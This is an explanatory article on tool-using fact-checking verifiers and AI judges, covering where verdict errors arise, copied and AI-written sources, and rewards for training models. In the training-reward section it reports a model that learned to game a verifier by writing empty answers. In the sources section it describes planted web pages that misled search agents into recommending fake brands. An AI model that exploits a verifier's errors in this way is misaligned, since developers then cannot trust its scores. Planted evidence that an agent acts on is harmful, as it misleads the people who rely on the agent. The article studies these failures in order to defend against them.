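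Before raising the limit on tool calls, a developer should test a higher one on the claims where the verifier ran out of calls. If many verdicts change from wrong to right, the extra calls are worth considering. Good candidates for extra calls include claims that need several records to settle and claims that something never happened. If the additional searches return the same pages, better queries or a different source will probably help more.

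The developer can then decide whether the additional web searches are worth the price per extra success. At $2.04, they would make sense for a claim about a drug dose but hardly for one about a basketball score. The developer should also count verdicts that change from right to wrong, because an extra search can turn up an outdated page.

A claim checker that runs out of calls can return "not enough information", an answer that most tests of question answering do not reward. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by McCleary and Ghawaly, an agent with no calls left had to answer from what it had found. A checker that stops because it ran out of calls should record that reason, so that someone with more money or time can resume the check. Resuming would be pointless for a claim that no record could settle.

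## When a verdict is wrong, which step failed?

Extra tool calls can correct a wrong verdict only if the search caused the mistake. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects the claim that a power plant generated 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023. It may never have found the operator's report, or it may have found the report and misread the unit. The verdict is the same in both cases, but a second search would help only in the first.

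A mistake can arise in five places:

| Step | What could go wrong with the plant claim |
|---|---|
| Source | The page gives a wrong or outdated figure |
| Retrieval | The operator's report exists, but it never reaches the judge |
| Decision to search again | The verifier stops too early, or searches on and swaps the report for a worse page |
| Judge | The report gives 3.2 terawatt-hours, and the judge doesn't see that this is the same amount |
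| Rules after the judge | The judge accepts the claim, but an automatic rule changes the verdict |

The rules in the last row are not domain-knowledge rules. They test whether the judge's reply is consistent and cites its evidence.

### Following the evidence to the judge

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through all of these steps except the first. The claims came from three benchmarks in which people had already marked the evidence. FEVER (100 claims) and FEVER 2.0 (93 claims, written to be difficult) use evidence from Wikipedia, while AVeriTeC (100 claims) pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web. One small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, controlled the searches and judged the claims.

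The researchers first used small stores that held only the marked evidence. For example, the FEVER store had 46 passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of annotator-written questions and answers. Almost any search finds the evidence in a store that small, so most of the remaining errors must come from later steps. The researchers then checked the same claims against the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents.

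The simplest procedure ran one search, which combined keywords with meaning, and gave the judge up to eight passages. Four others could search further:

- The **gate** asked the model whether the passages were enough and, if not, what was missing.
- The **question ledger** wrote up to three questions, searched for each, and followed up those still open.
- The **dependency controller** put its questions in order, so that it found out who founded a company before it asked where that person was born.
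- The **tool agent** chose its own searches and decided which passages to read.

With the small stores, a single search gave the judge all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The other procedures used two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain in accuracy. The dependency controller lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 percentage points, partly because the small model often failed to write its plan or intermediate answers in the required format.

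The single search still led to 78 wrong results. Of these, 62 concerned claims with marked evidence, and in 56 of those the judge had received all of that evidence. Four of the other six were technical failures, so better retrieval could have supplied missing evidence in only two cases.

The most common of these errors was an unnecessary "not enough information" label. The system gave this label to 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself chose "not enough information" for 15 of the 33. It labeled the other 18 as supported or refuted, but a rule then overturned its verdict.

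### The four rules and what they cost

After the judge replies, a program applies four rules. If a verdict fails any of them, the program replaces it with "not enough information". The table shows what the rules did to the 293 verdicts in the small-store test.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts overturned | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | The judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as the verdict, with confidence of at least 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
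| Coverage | For "supported", the judge reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | The verdict is "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution review | If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call confirms who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The remaining overturned verdicts were wrong both before and after the change. The rules barely reduced the number of correct verdicts on the two Wikipedia benchmarks, but on AVeriTeC they reduced it from 71 to 65 out of 100. A program that answered "refuted" every time would have got 66 right, because two thirds of those claims are false.

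Most of the AVeriTeC loss came from the attribution review, partly because its trigger was crude. One claim was that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria. The program treated "states" as a verb of speech and triggered a review of who had stated what. Another claim was that Milwaukee County had "declared" its first coronavirus case by a certain date. The judge refuted it from a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the review withheld the verdict.

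The stance rule failed in a different way. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day "is incapable of" honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence stating that the holiday does honour those contributions. The judge marked this passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. The rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

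In all five cases of this kind among the 33, the passage markings pointed to the right verdict, so the program could have used them instead of abstaining. Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 similar contradictions when they gave ten judges identical passages, and the markings were right in 19, which is too few for the program to follow them automatically. Asking the judge to resolve its own contradiction would require one more model call and no search.

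The harm a rule does also depends on the judge. Across the ten judges, of 9 to 122 billion parameters, the rules' net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15. The judge with the loss of 15 often labeled a claim supported but reported low coverage, so the coverage rule, which never fired in the main test, overturned 15 of its verdicts. This comparison used an earlier prompt and left out the attribution review.

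### When the judge abstains with the evidence in hand

Most of the 15 claims on which the judge itself abstained depend on how much a judge may infer from the evidence. In one case, the judge had a passage that called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, but it did not conclude that the film isn't horror. The benchmark counts this as an error, but abstaining is reasonable because a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge abstained on the grounds that this did not show whether the event had happened. A human fact-checker would usually call such a claim false.

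One abstention has a simpler remedy. The passages gave two counts and the claim gave a percentage, but the judge did not divide one count by the other. A verifier that sent the two counts to a code runner would have settled the claim.

These explanations are tentative, because Claude proposed the categories and nobody checked them independently. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts is more reliable, since it comes from the saved replies. "Complete evidence" means that the judge had everything the annotators had marked, which may not be enough to settle the claim.

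### What changed with the full collections

Accuracy fell sharply when the verifier had to search the full collections. Each cell shows the percentage of correct verdicts, first with the small stores and then with the full collections.

| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | About 1 |
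| Gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

With one search, the loss was 17 to 29 points, and no procedure recovered it. The tool agent looks better on two of the benchmarks, even though it delivered the complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search did. On 714 fresh Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower and made almost nine calls per claim.

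On Wikipedia, nearly all of the loss fell on FEVER claims whose right label was "not enough information", where the score dropped from 24 of 34 to 6 of 34. The added difficulty of searching explains little of it, since the single search was still right on 56 of the 66 claims that had evidence, compared with 57 in the small store. The small stores often held nothing on the subject of a "not enough information" claim, which made abstaining easy. In the full Wikipedia, the search returned related pages and the judge gave a decisive verdict. The researchers did not check whether the new evidence justified any of those verdicts.

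On AVeriTeC, missing evidence matters more. Annotators cited at least one page for 99 claims. The archived collection held all the cited pages for only 39 of those claims, and the single search brought all the cited pages to the judge for six. The 29-point difference reflects both the difficulty of finding pages and the change from annotators' tidy answers to raw web text.

Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers repeated the single search with the small stores, the judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, even though it received the same request for every claim. With the full collections, it changed 32. When they reran the full-collection test without reloading the model between calls, the gate scored one to four points higher than the single search, although it had shown no clear gain before. The team had also used all 293 claims while developing the system,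 which could have affected both the scores and the comparisons between procedures. Each benchmark contributed only about 100 claims, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit from further searching.

### Does a stronger judge change the result?

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. They used 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media that a verifier checks against 394,269 scientific abstracts. They varied the evidence but kept the prompt the same. In a further test, the model could ask for a second search when it was not ready to decide, which it did for about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a third of the ClimateCheck claims.

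| What the judge received | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| The claim and one keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The claim and an optional second search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The claim and the annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The second search added six correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and lost two on ClimateCheck, a loss well within the noise. The gain may come from the extra passages rather than the decision to search again, because the second round supplied eight passages and the first only three. When two Claude models reviewed 40 errors from the wider study, both attributed 38% of them to mistaken or debatable labels.

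Opus did far better on AVeriTeC with no evidence than with search results. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, so the model may have learned many of the answers in training, which it could not do for a new claim. Some of the drop with search may also be proper caution, since a judge that must rely on three irrelevant passages ought to answer "not enough information", but the scores don't show how often this happened.

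In both studies, a second round of searching recovered little of what poor retrieval lost. Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the primary bottleneck, but most of the small-store errors in the other study came after retrieval. The studies used different judge models, which explains much of this apparent disagreement. Given the annotators' evidence on AVeriTeC, Opus was right on 87.3% of claims and the 9-billion-parameter model on 65.0%, or 71% before the rules were applied. Given search results, they scored 38.1% and 36.0%. The samples and search methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a better judge seems to help a great deal when it has the annotators' evidence and very little when it has only search results.

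*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) locates errors in the same way for another task, finding the one scientific paper that fits a description. Li and Zhao gave 540 such questions to GPT-5.6 Luna under several search policies. They recorded whether the right paper appeared in the results and whether the agent then searched inside it.

| Outcome | Whole question as the query | Short keywords | Keywords plus forced reading |
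|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 96 | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong, paper never appeared | 333 | 64 | 62 |
| Wrong, paper appeared but the agent never opened it | 67 | 277 | 273 |
| Wrong, agent opened the paper | 44 | 66 | 71 |

Better queries nearly always brought the right paper into the results, but in most of the cases where retrieval had previously failed, the agent now failed to open the paper. Li and Zhao then made the agent open an unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27.4% more calls to read inside papers, but accuracy stayed at 24.6%. The forced calls mostly went to the wrong papers, with 1,720 of them reaching the right one on only 22 questions. The new policy corrected 60 answers and spoiled 60 others, changes that would not show up in a comparison of the two accuracy scores. They ran each policy only once, and they had stocked the collection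 with the target papers, which probably makes the retrieval figures too favorable.

Extra searching therefore doesn't reliably correct wrong verdicts in these 2026 models. None of the ten judges in that comparison was a leading commercial model, so it is still unclear whether the strongest models also give verdicts that contradict their own reasoning, or whether the rules also turn some of their right verdicts wrong.

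### When the source is at fault

None of these measurements detects a bad source, because a verifier can read a wrong figure correctly and pass every rule. Sources can mislead a verifier by being out of date, copying one another, repeating a model's mistake, or being deliberately deceptive.

Copies make one source look like many. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models either one news report or three identical reports from different outlets, and asked whether false statements about invented people were true. The table gives the share of false statements that each model accepted.

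| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note did not really solve the problem even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then rejected the true statements too. Removing the copies before passing the reports to the judge worked better. In a test with 15,084 real articles into which researchers had inserted claims, giving phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Copies that a model had reworded and padded with invented details were harder to detect, and phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims in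 them.

Requiring two separate sources offers less protection if a program decides what counts as separate. The researchers' text-matching program recognised 92% of lightly edited copies. Given ten copies of one story, it has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. An attacker can therefore defeat the rule by publishing more copies.

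Tracing evidence to its origin is a better test of whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs its judge to group sources by the original interview, measurement or data set behind them. Ten news sites that repeat the plant operator's press release would count as one source, and a regulator's own meter readings would count as a second.

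A claim may also match a page that another model, or the same one, made up. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified about 16% of the pages cited by AI search engines as AI-generated, and 27.8% of those cited by Microsoft's Copilot. AI-written pages can be accurate, and AI-text detectors make mistakes, so these figures are not error rates. But checking a claim against such a page may amount to a model checking itself. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), even one retrieved article written by the model itself disproportionately influenced its answer.

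Planted pages are the hardest case because people write them to pass a check. In March 2026, a television investigation invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and filled the web with fake reviews of it. Several chatbots then recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on ten agents under controlled conditions. It kept the fake brands and the false claims about them the same but varied the planted pages, from bare assertions to pages with ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows how often three of the agents recommended a fake brand after seeing a planted page about it.

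| Agent | Bare claim | Claim with fake proof | Bare claim, agent warned | Fake proof, agent warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |

The warning told agents to beware of manipulated pages. Across all ten, it raised the share of runs in which the agent looked for and opened independent evidence from about 2% to 17%. The warned agents did this equally often for every kind of planted page, but their rate of recommending fake brands rose from 28.6% with bare claims to 38.6% with fake proof. Less checking therefore can't explain the extra failures. Bi and colleagues studied shopping advice, though, and an agent that has to rate a single claim might be more careful.

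A verifier can't rely on its judge to recognize fabricated text. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) showed four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models could not tell a fabricated article from genuine news.

### How to find the failing step

A developer can locate most of these errors by saving outputs that the verifier already produces: each query and its results, the passages that reached the judge, the judge's full reply, its verdict before the rules were applied, and the final verdict with the name of any rule that changed it. The developer then runs the verifier on claims with known answers and known evidence, and looks for the first step that went wrong.

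| What the log shows | Where to look first | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is not in the collection, or the page itself is wrong | Source | Add a source with a separate origin |
| The evidence is in the collection but not in the results | Retrieval | Change the queries or the search method |
| The evidence was in the results, but the verifier never opened it or later dropped it | Decision to search again, or choice of passages | Change how the verifier picks pages and when it stops |
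| The judge had the evidence and its first verdict was wrong | Judge | Use a stronger judge, or state which inferences it may make |
| The first verdict was right and the final one wrong | Rules | Narrow the rule or its trigger |

Pavlíček and colleagues sorted the single search's errors on claims with evidence this way. With the small stores, 56 of the 62 errors fell in the last two rows. With the full collections, the evidence was missing from the collection or the search results in 65 of 90 errors. A developer who had tested only with the small stores would have worked on the judge and the rules instead of the larger problem of missing evidence.

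The first gap in the log is a strong hint about why a verdict was wrong, but not proof, because other evidence may be enough to reach the right verdict. For 60 AVeriTeC claims, the full collection lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited, but the single search still led to the right verdict on 23 of them.

Two further tests make the log easier to interpret. The first, which Usmanova and colleagues recommend, is to give the judge the known evidence directly, to see how much a perfect search could add. The second is to send the judge identical requests twice. If 20 of 293 verdicts change between the two runs, correcting five verdicts isn't enough to show that a new search method is better.

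Some test claims should have "not enough information" as their correct label. These claims have no marked evidence to trace, so the developer has to count how often the judge gives a decisive verdict anyway and read the passages it cites. Without such claims, the test would have missed nearly all of the loss on Wikipedia.

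## Do tools make AI judges and training rewards more reliable?

A verifier's repeated mistakes do the most harm when other systems depend on its verdicts. This is common in evaluation, where a judge picks the better of two answers to the same question and researchers rank models by how often each wins. It is also common in training, where a verifier scores each of a model's attempts and the model learns from that score, called the *reward*.

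Suppose one answer gives the power plant's 2023 output correctly in a clumsy sentence, and another gives a wrong figure in fluent prose. A judge without tools may prefer the second for its style, and a model trained on that judge's choices will become more fluent but no more accurate. A judge with a lookup tool can avoid this mistake, but only if it looks up the figure and gives the result enough weight.

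### A judge that decides whether tools would help

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adds tools to an ordinary judge. A language model first considers a few questions about each answer, such as whether running code would help check it. If no tool looks useful, the ordinary judge decides alone. If a tool looks useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

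The system has a fact-checker, a code checker and a maths checker. The fact-checker works like SAFE without the relevance step, so it also checks statements that aren't relevant to the question. The code checker runs the program and can write its own tests. The maths checker also runs code, but it needed separate instructions because the code checker did poorly on maths in early trials. A language model then reads the results for both answers and picks one.

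The researchers tested the system on pairs of answers where they knew which was better. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts, then inserted one to three errors into one of them. For programming, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. They also used 483 pairs from RewardMATH, an existing set of mathematics solutions. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer; random guessing would score 50%. ArenaHard is a widely used judge with a detailed prompt that instructs GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the two it is judging.

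| Pairs | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming | ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

The programming gains are the largest, partly because the ordinary judges did worse than chance. They tended to prefer GPT-4's faulty code to the correct solution, possibly because models favour text that resembles their own. Of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 40-point gain, 19 points only brought it up to chance, so the other 21 are better evidence that running the code helped.

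On factual answers, the more detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 78% without any searches, and adding tools to that prompt raised it by only two more points. Anyone who compares a tool-using judge with a simply prompted one may therefore credit the tools with an improvement that a better prompt would also have produced. Human raters picked the better answer in about 77% of the cases they did not call a tie, so the inserted errors were hard to spot.

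Tools did not always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that the researchers chose because GPT-4o had answered them wrongly, the tool-using judges stayed near 56%, and ArenaHard without tools beat all of them. If GPT-4o also directs the check, it may repeat its misunderstanding in code, which would help explain why the tools did so much better on RewardMATH. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code-running process added errors.

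Accuracy fell by at most about 2 points on general chat and safety questions, for which the tools were not designed. The system left 73.9% of these pairs to the ordinary judge. The researchers read 30 of the pairs where the system had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and six of those also involved an unsuitable tool. These cases all fall outside the tools' intended use, so they can't explain the poor result on hard mathematics.

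The steps built around the tools also mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without those steps, its judgements did not improve notably on any of four data sets, and it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. Newer models handle tools better and may need less guidance.

### Training a judge to use tools

A judge can also learn when to call a tool. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained an early example, Themis, based on the seven-billion-parameter model Vicuna. Themis could use seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a calendar and a web search, before scoring an answer. On the researchers' own test set, it picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a version without tools. Accuracy improved most on translation, from 33.7% to 90.9%, but fell from 72.4% to 64.9%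 on questions that needed a web search.

Themis did not do as well on other tests. Findeis et al. ran it on their own pairs, where it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, though their data lacked the unit tests that its code tool uses. You et al. ran it on three public benchmarks, where it scored between 50.2% and 52.0%, little better than guessing. The high score on the original test set is therefore weak evidence of how Themis would judge other answers.

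*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge trained to write and run Python. During training, a wrong verdict scores 0. A correct verdict scores 1 if the judge followed the required format and its code ran without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. On safety and general chat questions, a correct verdict scores 1 only if the judge used no tool, which teaches it when not to use one.

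The table gives accuracy on a benchmark of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following answers whose correctness is known.

| Model and task | No tool | Python, no extra training | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, picking the better of two | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, picking the better of two | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, scoring each answer alone | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
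| Qwen3-8B, scoring each answer alone | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |

Access to Python barely helped until the models had learned to use it. Some of the improvement in the last column comes from general practice at judging. To separate this from the effect of using code, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with code execution switched off. The version with code did better on reasoning and following instructions, while the text-only version did slightly better on chat and safety.

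In one example of what code adds, the judges compared two responses to a prompt asking for a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. Using code, TIR-Judge counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, found lower-case text in the second, and chose the first. Untrained Qwen3-8B counted without code, got 23 and 20, and then chose the second response on the grounds that it had more Os.

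However, Python can't supply a missing fact. On the factual questions of another benchmark, the eight-billion-parameter TIR-Judge scored 64.8%, while the much larger Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. TIR-Judge would need a data lookup to close that gap.

A survey by You and colleagues compared five judges that use tools or several checking steps with three that only reason in text, and found "no uniform agentic advantage". On the RM-Bench benchmark, one of the five, TIR-Judge, scored 83.7% and the best text-only judge 73.9%, but the other four scored below all three text-only judges. On JudgeBench, the survey lists TIR-Judge at 66.7%, just below the best text-only judge at 67.7%, although Xu and colleagues report 72.0% for TIR-Judge. The judges are built on different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools.

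In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) later trained Qwen3-4B to check a mathematical solution forwards from the problem to the answer, and then backwards from the answer to the problem's conditions. This verifier can run Python up to three times in each direction. To test it, they had another model write 128 solutions to each problem and let the verifier choose one. The table gives the share of problems for which it chose a correct solution.

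| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Two-way check without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Two-way check with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the more thorough checking procedure. Python added 1.6 points on MATH500 (eight of 500 problems), but only one problem when there were 64 solutions to choose from. The full procedure took 2.7 times as long as a single reading by Qwen3-4B.

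The paper's headline result is a 25.2-point lead on MATH500 over a model that gives each solution a single overall score. The lead is only 8.8 points over a model that scores every step. On the easier GSM8K problems, that step-by-step model is ahead, 95.4% to 93.3%.

### How a verdict trains a model

These results show how often a judge is right about answers that already exist. Training is a harder test, because the model's answers change in response to the judge's errors.

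In a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight. The verifier gives each answer a reward, and a formula turns the reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the verifier gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects:

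- **One of three right answers rejected:** The two accepted answers get an advantage of about 1.7. The six others, including the right answer that the verifier rejected, get −0.6. Training makes that right answer less likely.
- **The only right answer rejected:** All eight rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.
- **One of eight wrong answers accepted:** The accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the other seven get −0.4. Training strongly favours the mistake.

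A false accept that is rare in a test can become common in training. If a certain kind of wrong answer passes once, the model will write it more often, and each further pass reinforces it. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the model has learned to raise its reward by exploiting the verifier's errors rather than by doing the task better.

False rejects mostly slow learning. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in its coding benchmarks would slow learning if developers used them as rewards, because a correct program would fail on every attempt.

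Accuracy also doesn't measure how finely a judge distinguishes between answers. A judge that gives all eight answers in a group the same score provides no signal, even if the score is fair. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures, separately from accuracy, how many pairs of answers in a group a judge tells apart and how many groups produce any signal.

### Matching rules reject too much, and models accept too much

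Training on mathematics usually relies on simple matching programs to check answers, and these may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". A language model can recognise that the two are equal, but it can also accept a wrong answer.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often matching programs accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics data sets and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers accepted by each of three common programs were correct. But the programs rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder data sets. On general science questions, one program rejected more than half of the correct answers. The programs rejected a larger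 share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers can take more forms.

The researchers then combined the two methods. A program checked each answer first, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the program alone as the reward raised its average to 55.0%. When an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the rejected answers, the average reached 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer.

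Training the small model to be a better verifier improved its performance on a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, but made it a worse training reward.

| Measure | Small model as released | After training as a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were right | 68% | 73% |
| Right answers it accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Best mathematics score of the model it rewarded | 57.3% | 55.6% |

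After about 450 training steps, the rewards from the newly trained verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers fell. The model had learned to write empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and its benchmark scores collapsed. The 55.6% is its best score before the collapse. A developer choosing between the two verifiers by accuracy would have picked the one that the model learned to exploit.

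Even the first verifier accepted 23.6% of the answers with no content that the researchers gave it, compared with 29.5% for the trained version. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to discover this flaw during training, so a stronger model might have found it.

Larger verifiers were usually harder to mislead. However, while Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters accepted only 0.4% of the empty answers, a mathematics-specialised version of the same size accepted 18.9%.

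Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning did much better. The two in the study, both called xVerify, accepted only 0.2% of the empty answers. When the larger one supplied the rewards for a full training run, they stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues argue that an answer's wording can mislead a verifier's written reasoning. But both xVerify models come from the same project, so their training data might matter as much as their lack of written reasoning.

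The matching program is the only tool in these experiments and the hardest part to fool. An empty answer gives it nothing to match with the reference. In the combined design, however, every answer the program rejects goes to the language model, including the empty ones. This second check recovers correct answers but also makes reward hacking possible again. A developer could prevent some of it by having a program discard answers with no readable final result before they reach the model.

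In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce both kinds of error through a verifier's training data. They gathered more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models and discarded the easy cases, on which several smaller verifiers agreed. A stronger model then judged the remaining answers, and people labelled those still in dispute.

To reduce false rejects, the researchers had a model rewrite each reference formula in one to three equivalent forms, and an algebra program confirmed they were equal. To reduce other errors, they had experts review 5,000 judgements and wrote new training examples based on the mistakes the experts found. Some of these mistakes depend on the question. For instance, if the task is to simplify an expression, an answer that equals the reference but isn't simplified is wrong, although a program that tests only for equality would accept it.

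CompassVerifier can also label an answer "invalid" instead of correct or incorrect. The label covers truncated or repetitive answers and refusals, as well as questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. Training should handle faulty answers and faulty questions differently. A repetitive answer should receive no reward, but a question with a wrong reference answer should be removed from the training data, because any reward for it would be misleading.

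Feng and colleagues instead took their training rewards from CoSineVerifier, which can compare formulas by running code.

### Rewards for factual answers

A factual request such as "Tell me about this power plant" has no single reference answer. A verifier can reward precision, the share of the answer's claims that it finds supported. This reward has weaknesses even if the verifier judges every claim correctly.

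As in an evaluation, a single safe sentence such as "The plant generates electricity" earns full marks for precision. Vague claims are also safer than exact ones: "The plant produced a large amount of power in 2023" is almost certain to pass, while "3.2 million megawatt-hours" may fail. If the verifier filters out claims that no tool can check, the model can fill its answer with praise for the plant without penalty. If the verifier counts those claims as unsupported, the model learns to avoid reasonable opinions and explanations.

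Song and colleagues found that inconclusive searches are common, so reward designers face a similar choice about how to score unresolved claims. Counting them as wrong pushes the model towards well-documented subjects and away from true but obscure facts, while ignoring them lets the model invent details that no web page mentions.

One response is to reward detail as well as accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* combines a reward for factual precision with rewards for detail and relevance. An invented example shows why all three are needed. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, and let the reward be

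precision + 0.2 × ln(1 + *S*).

The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. Here are four possible answers to the question about the plant:

| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision alone | With detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| A good, detailed answer | 12 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| A long answer, half of it unsupported | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
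| A list of true facts about electricity in general | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.74 |

Rewarding precision alone ranks the single safe sentence above the good answer. Adding the reward for detail fixes that, but it also ranks the half-unsupported answer above the safe sentence and the irrelevant list first. A relevance reward of 0.5 for answers that address the question would raise the good answer's score to 1.81, above the list's.

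The weights determine what the model learns. If the weight on detail were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the safe sentence would score 1.07 and the good answer 1.06, so the model would again learn to say as little as possible. With too much weight on detail, it would learn to pad its answers with doubtful claims.

Relevance is hard to check with a tool. A search can confirm that a statement about electricity is true, but it usually takes a language model to decide whether the statement helps someone who asked about one power plant. The relevance part of the reward therefore has the same weaknesses as an AI judge without tools, including a possible preference for fluent writing.

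### Checking the reward during training

Rewards are harder to exploit when they depend on something other than the model's own text. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer programs, describes a judge called ProRe that runs its own checks in the live environment instead of only reading a record of the agent's actions. For example, such a judge can verify that an agent saved a file by looking for it. The survey reports that this makes rewards more precise and agents more successful, but that keeping judges reliable through long training remains an open problem.

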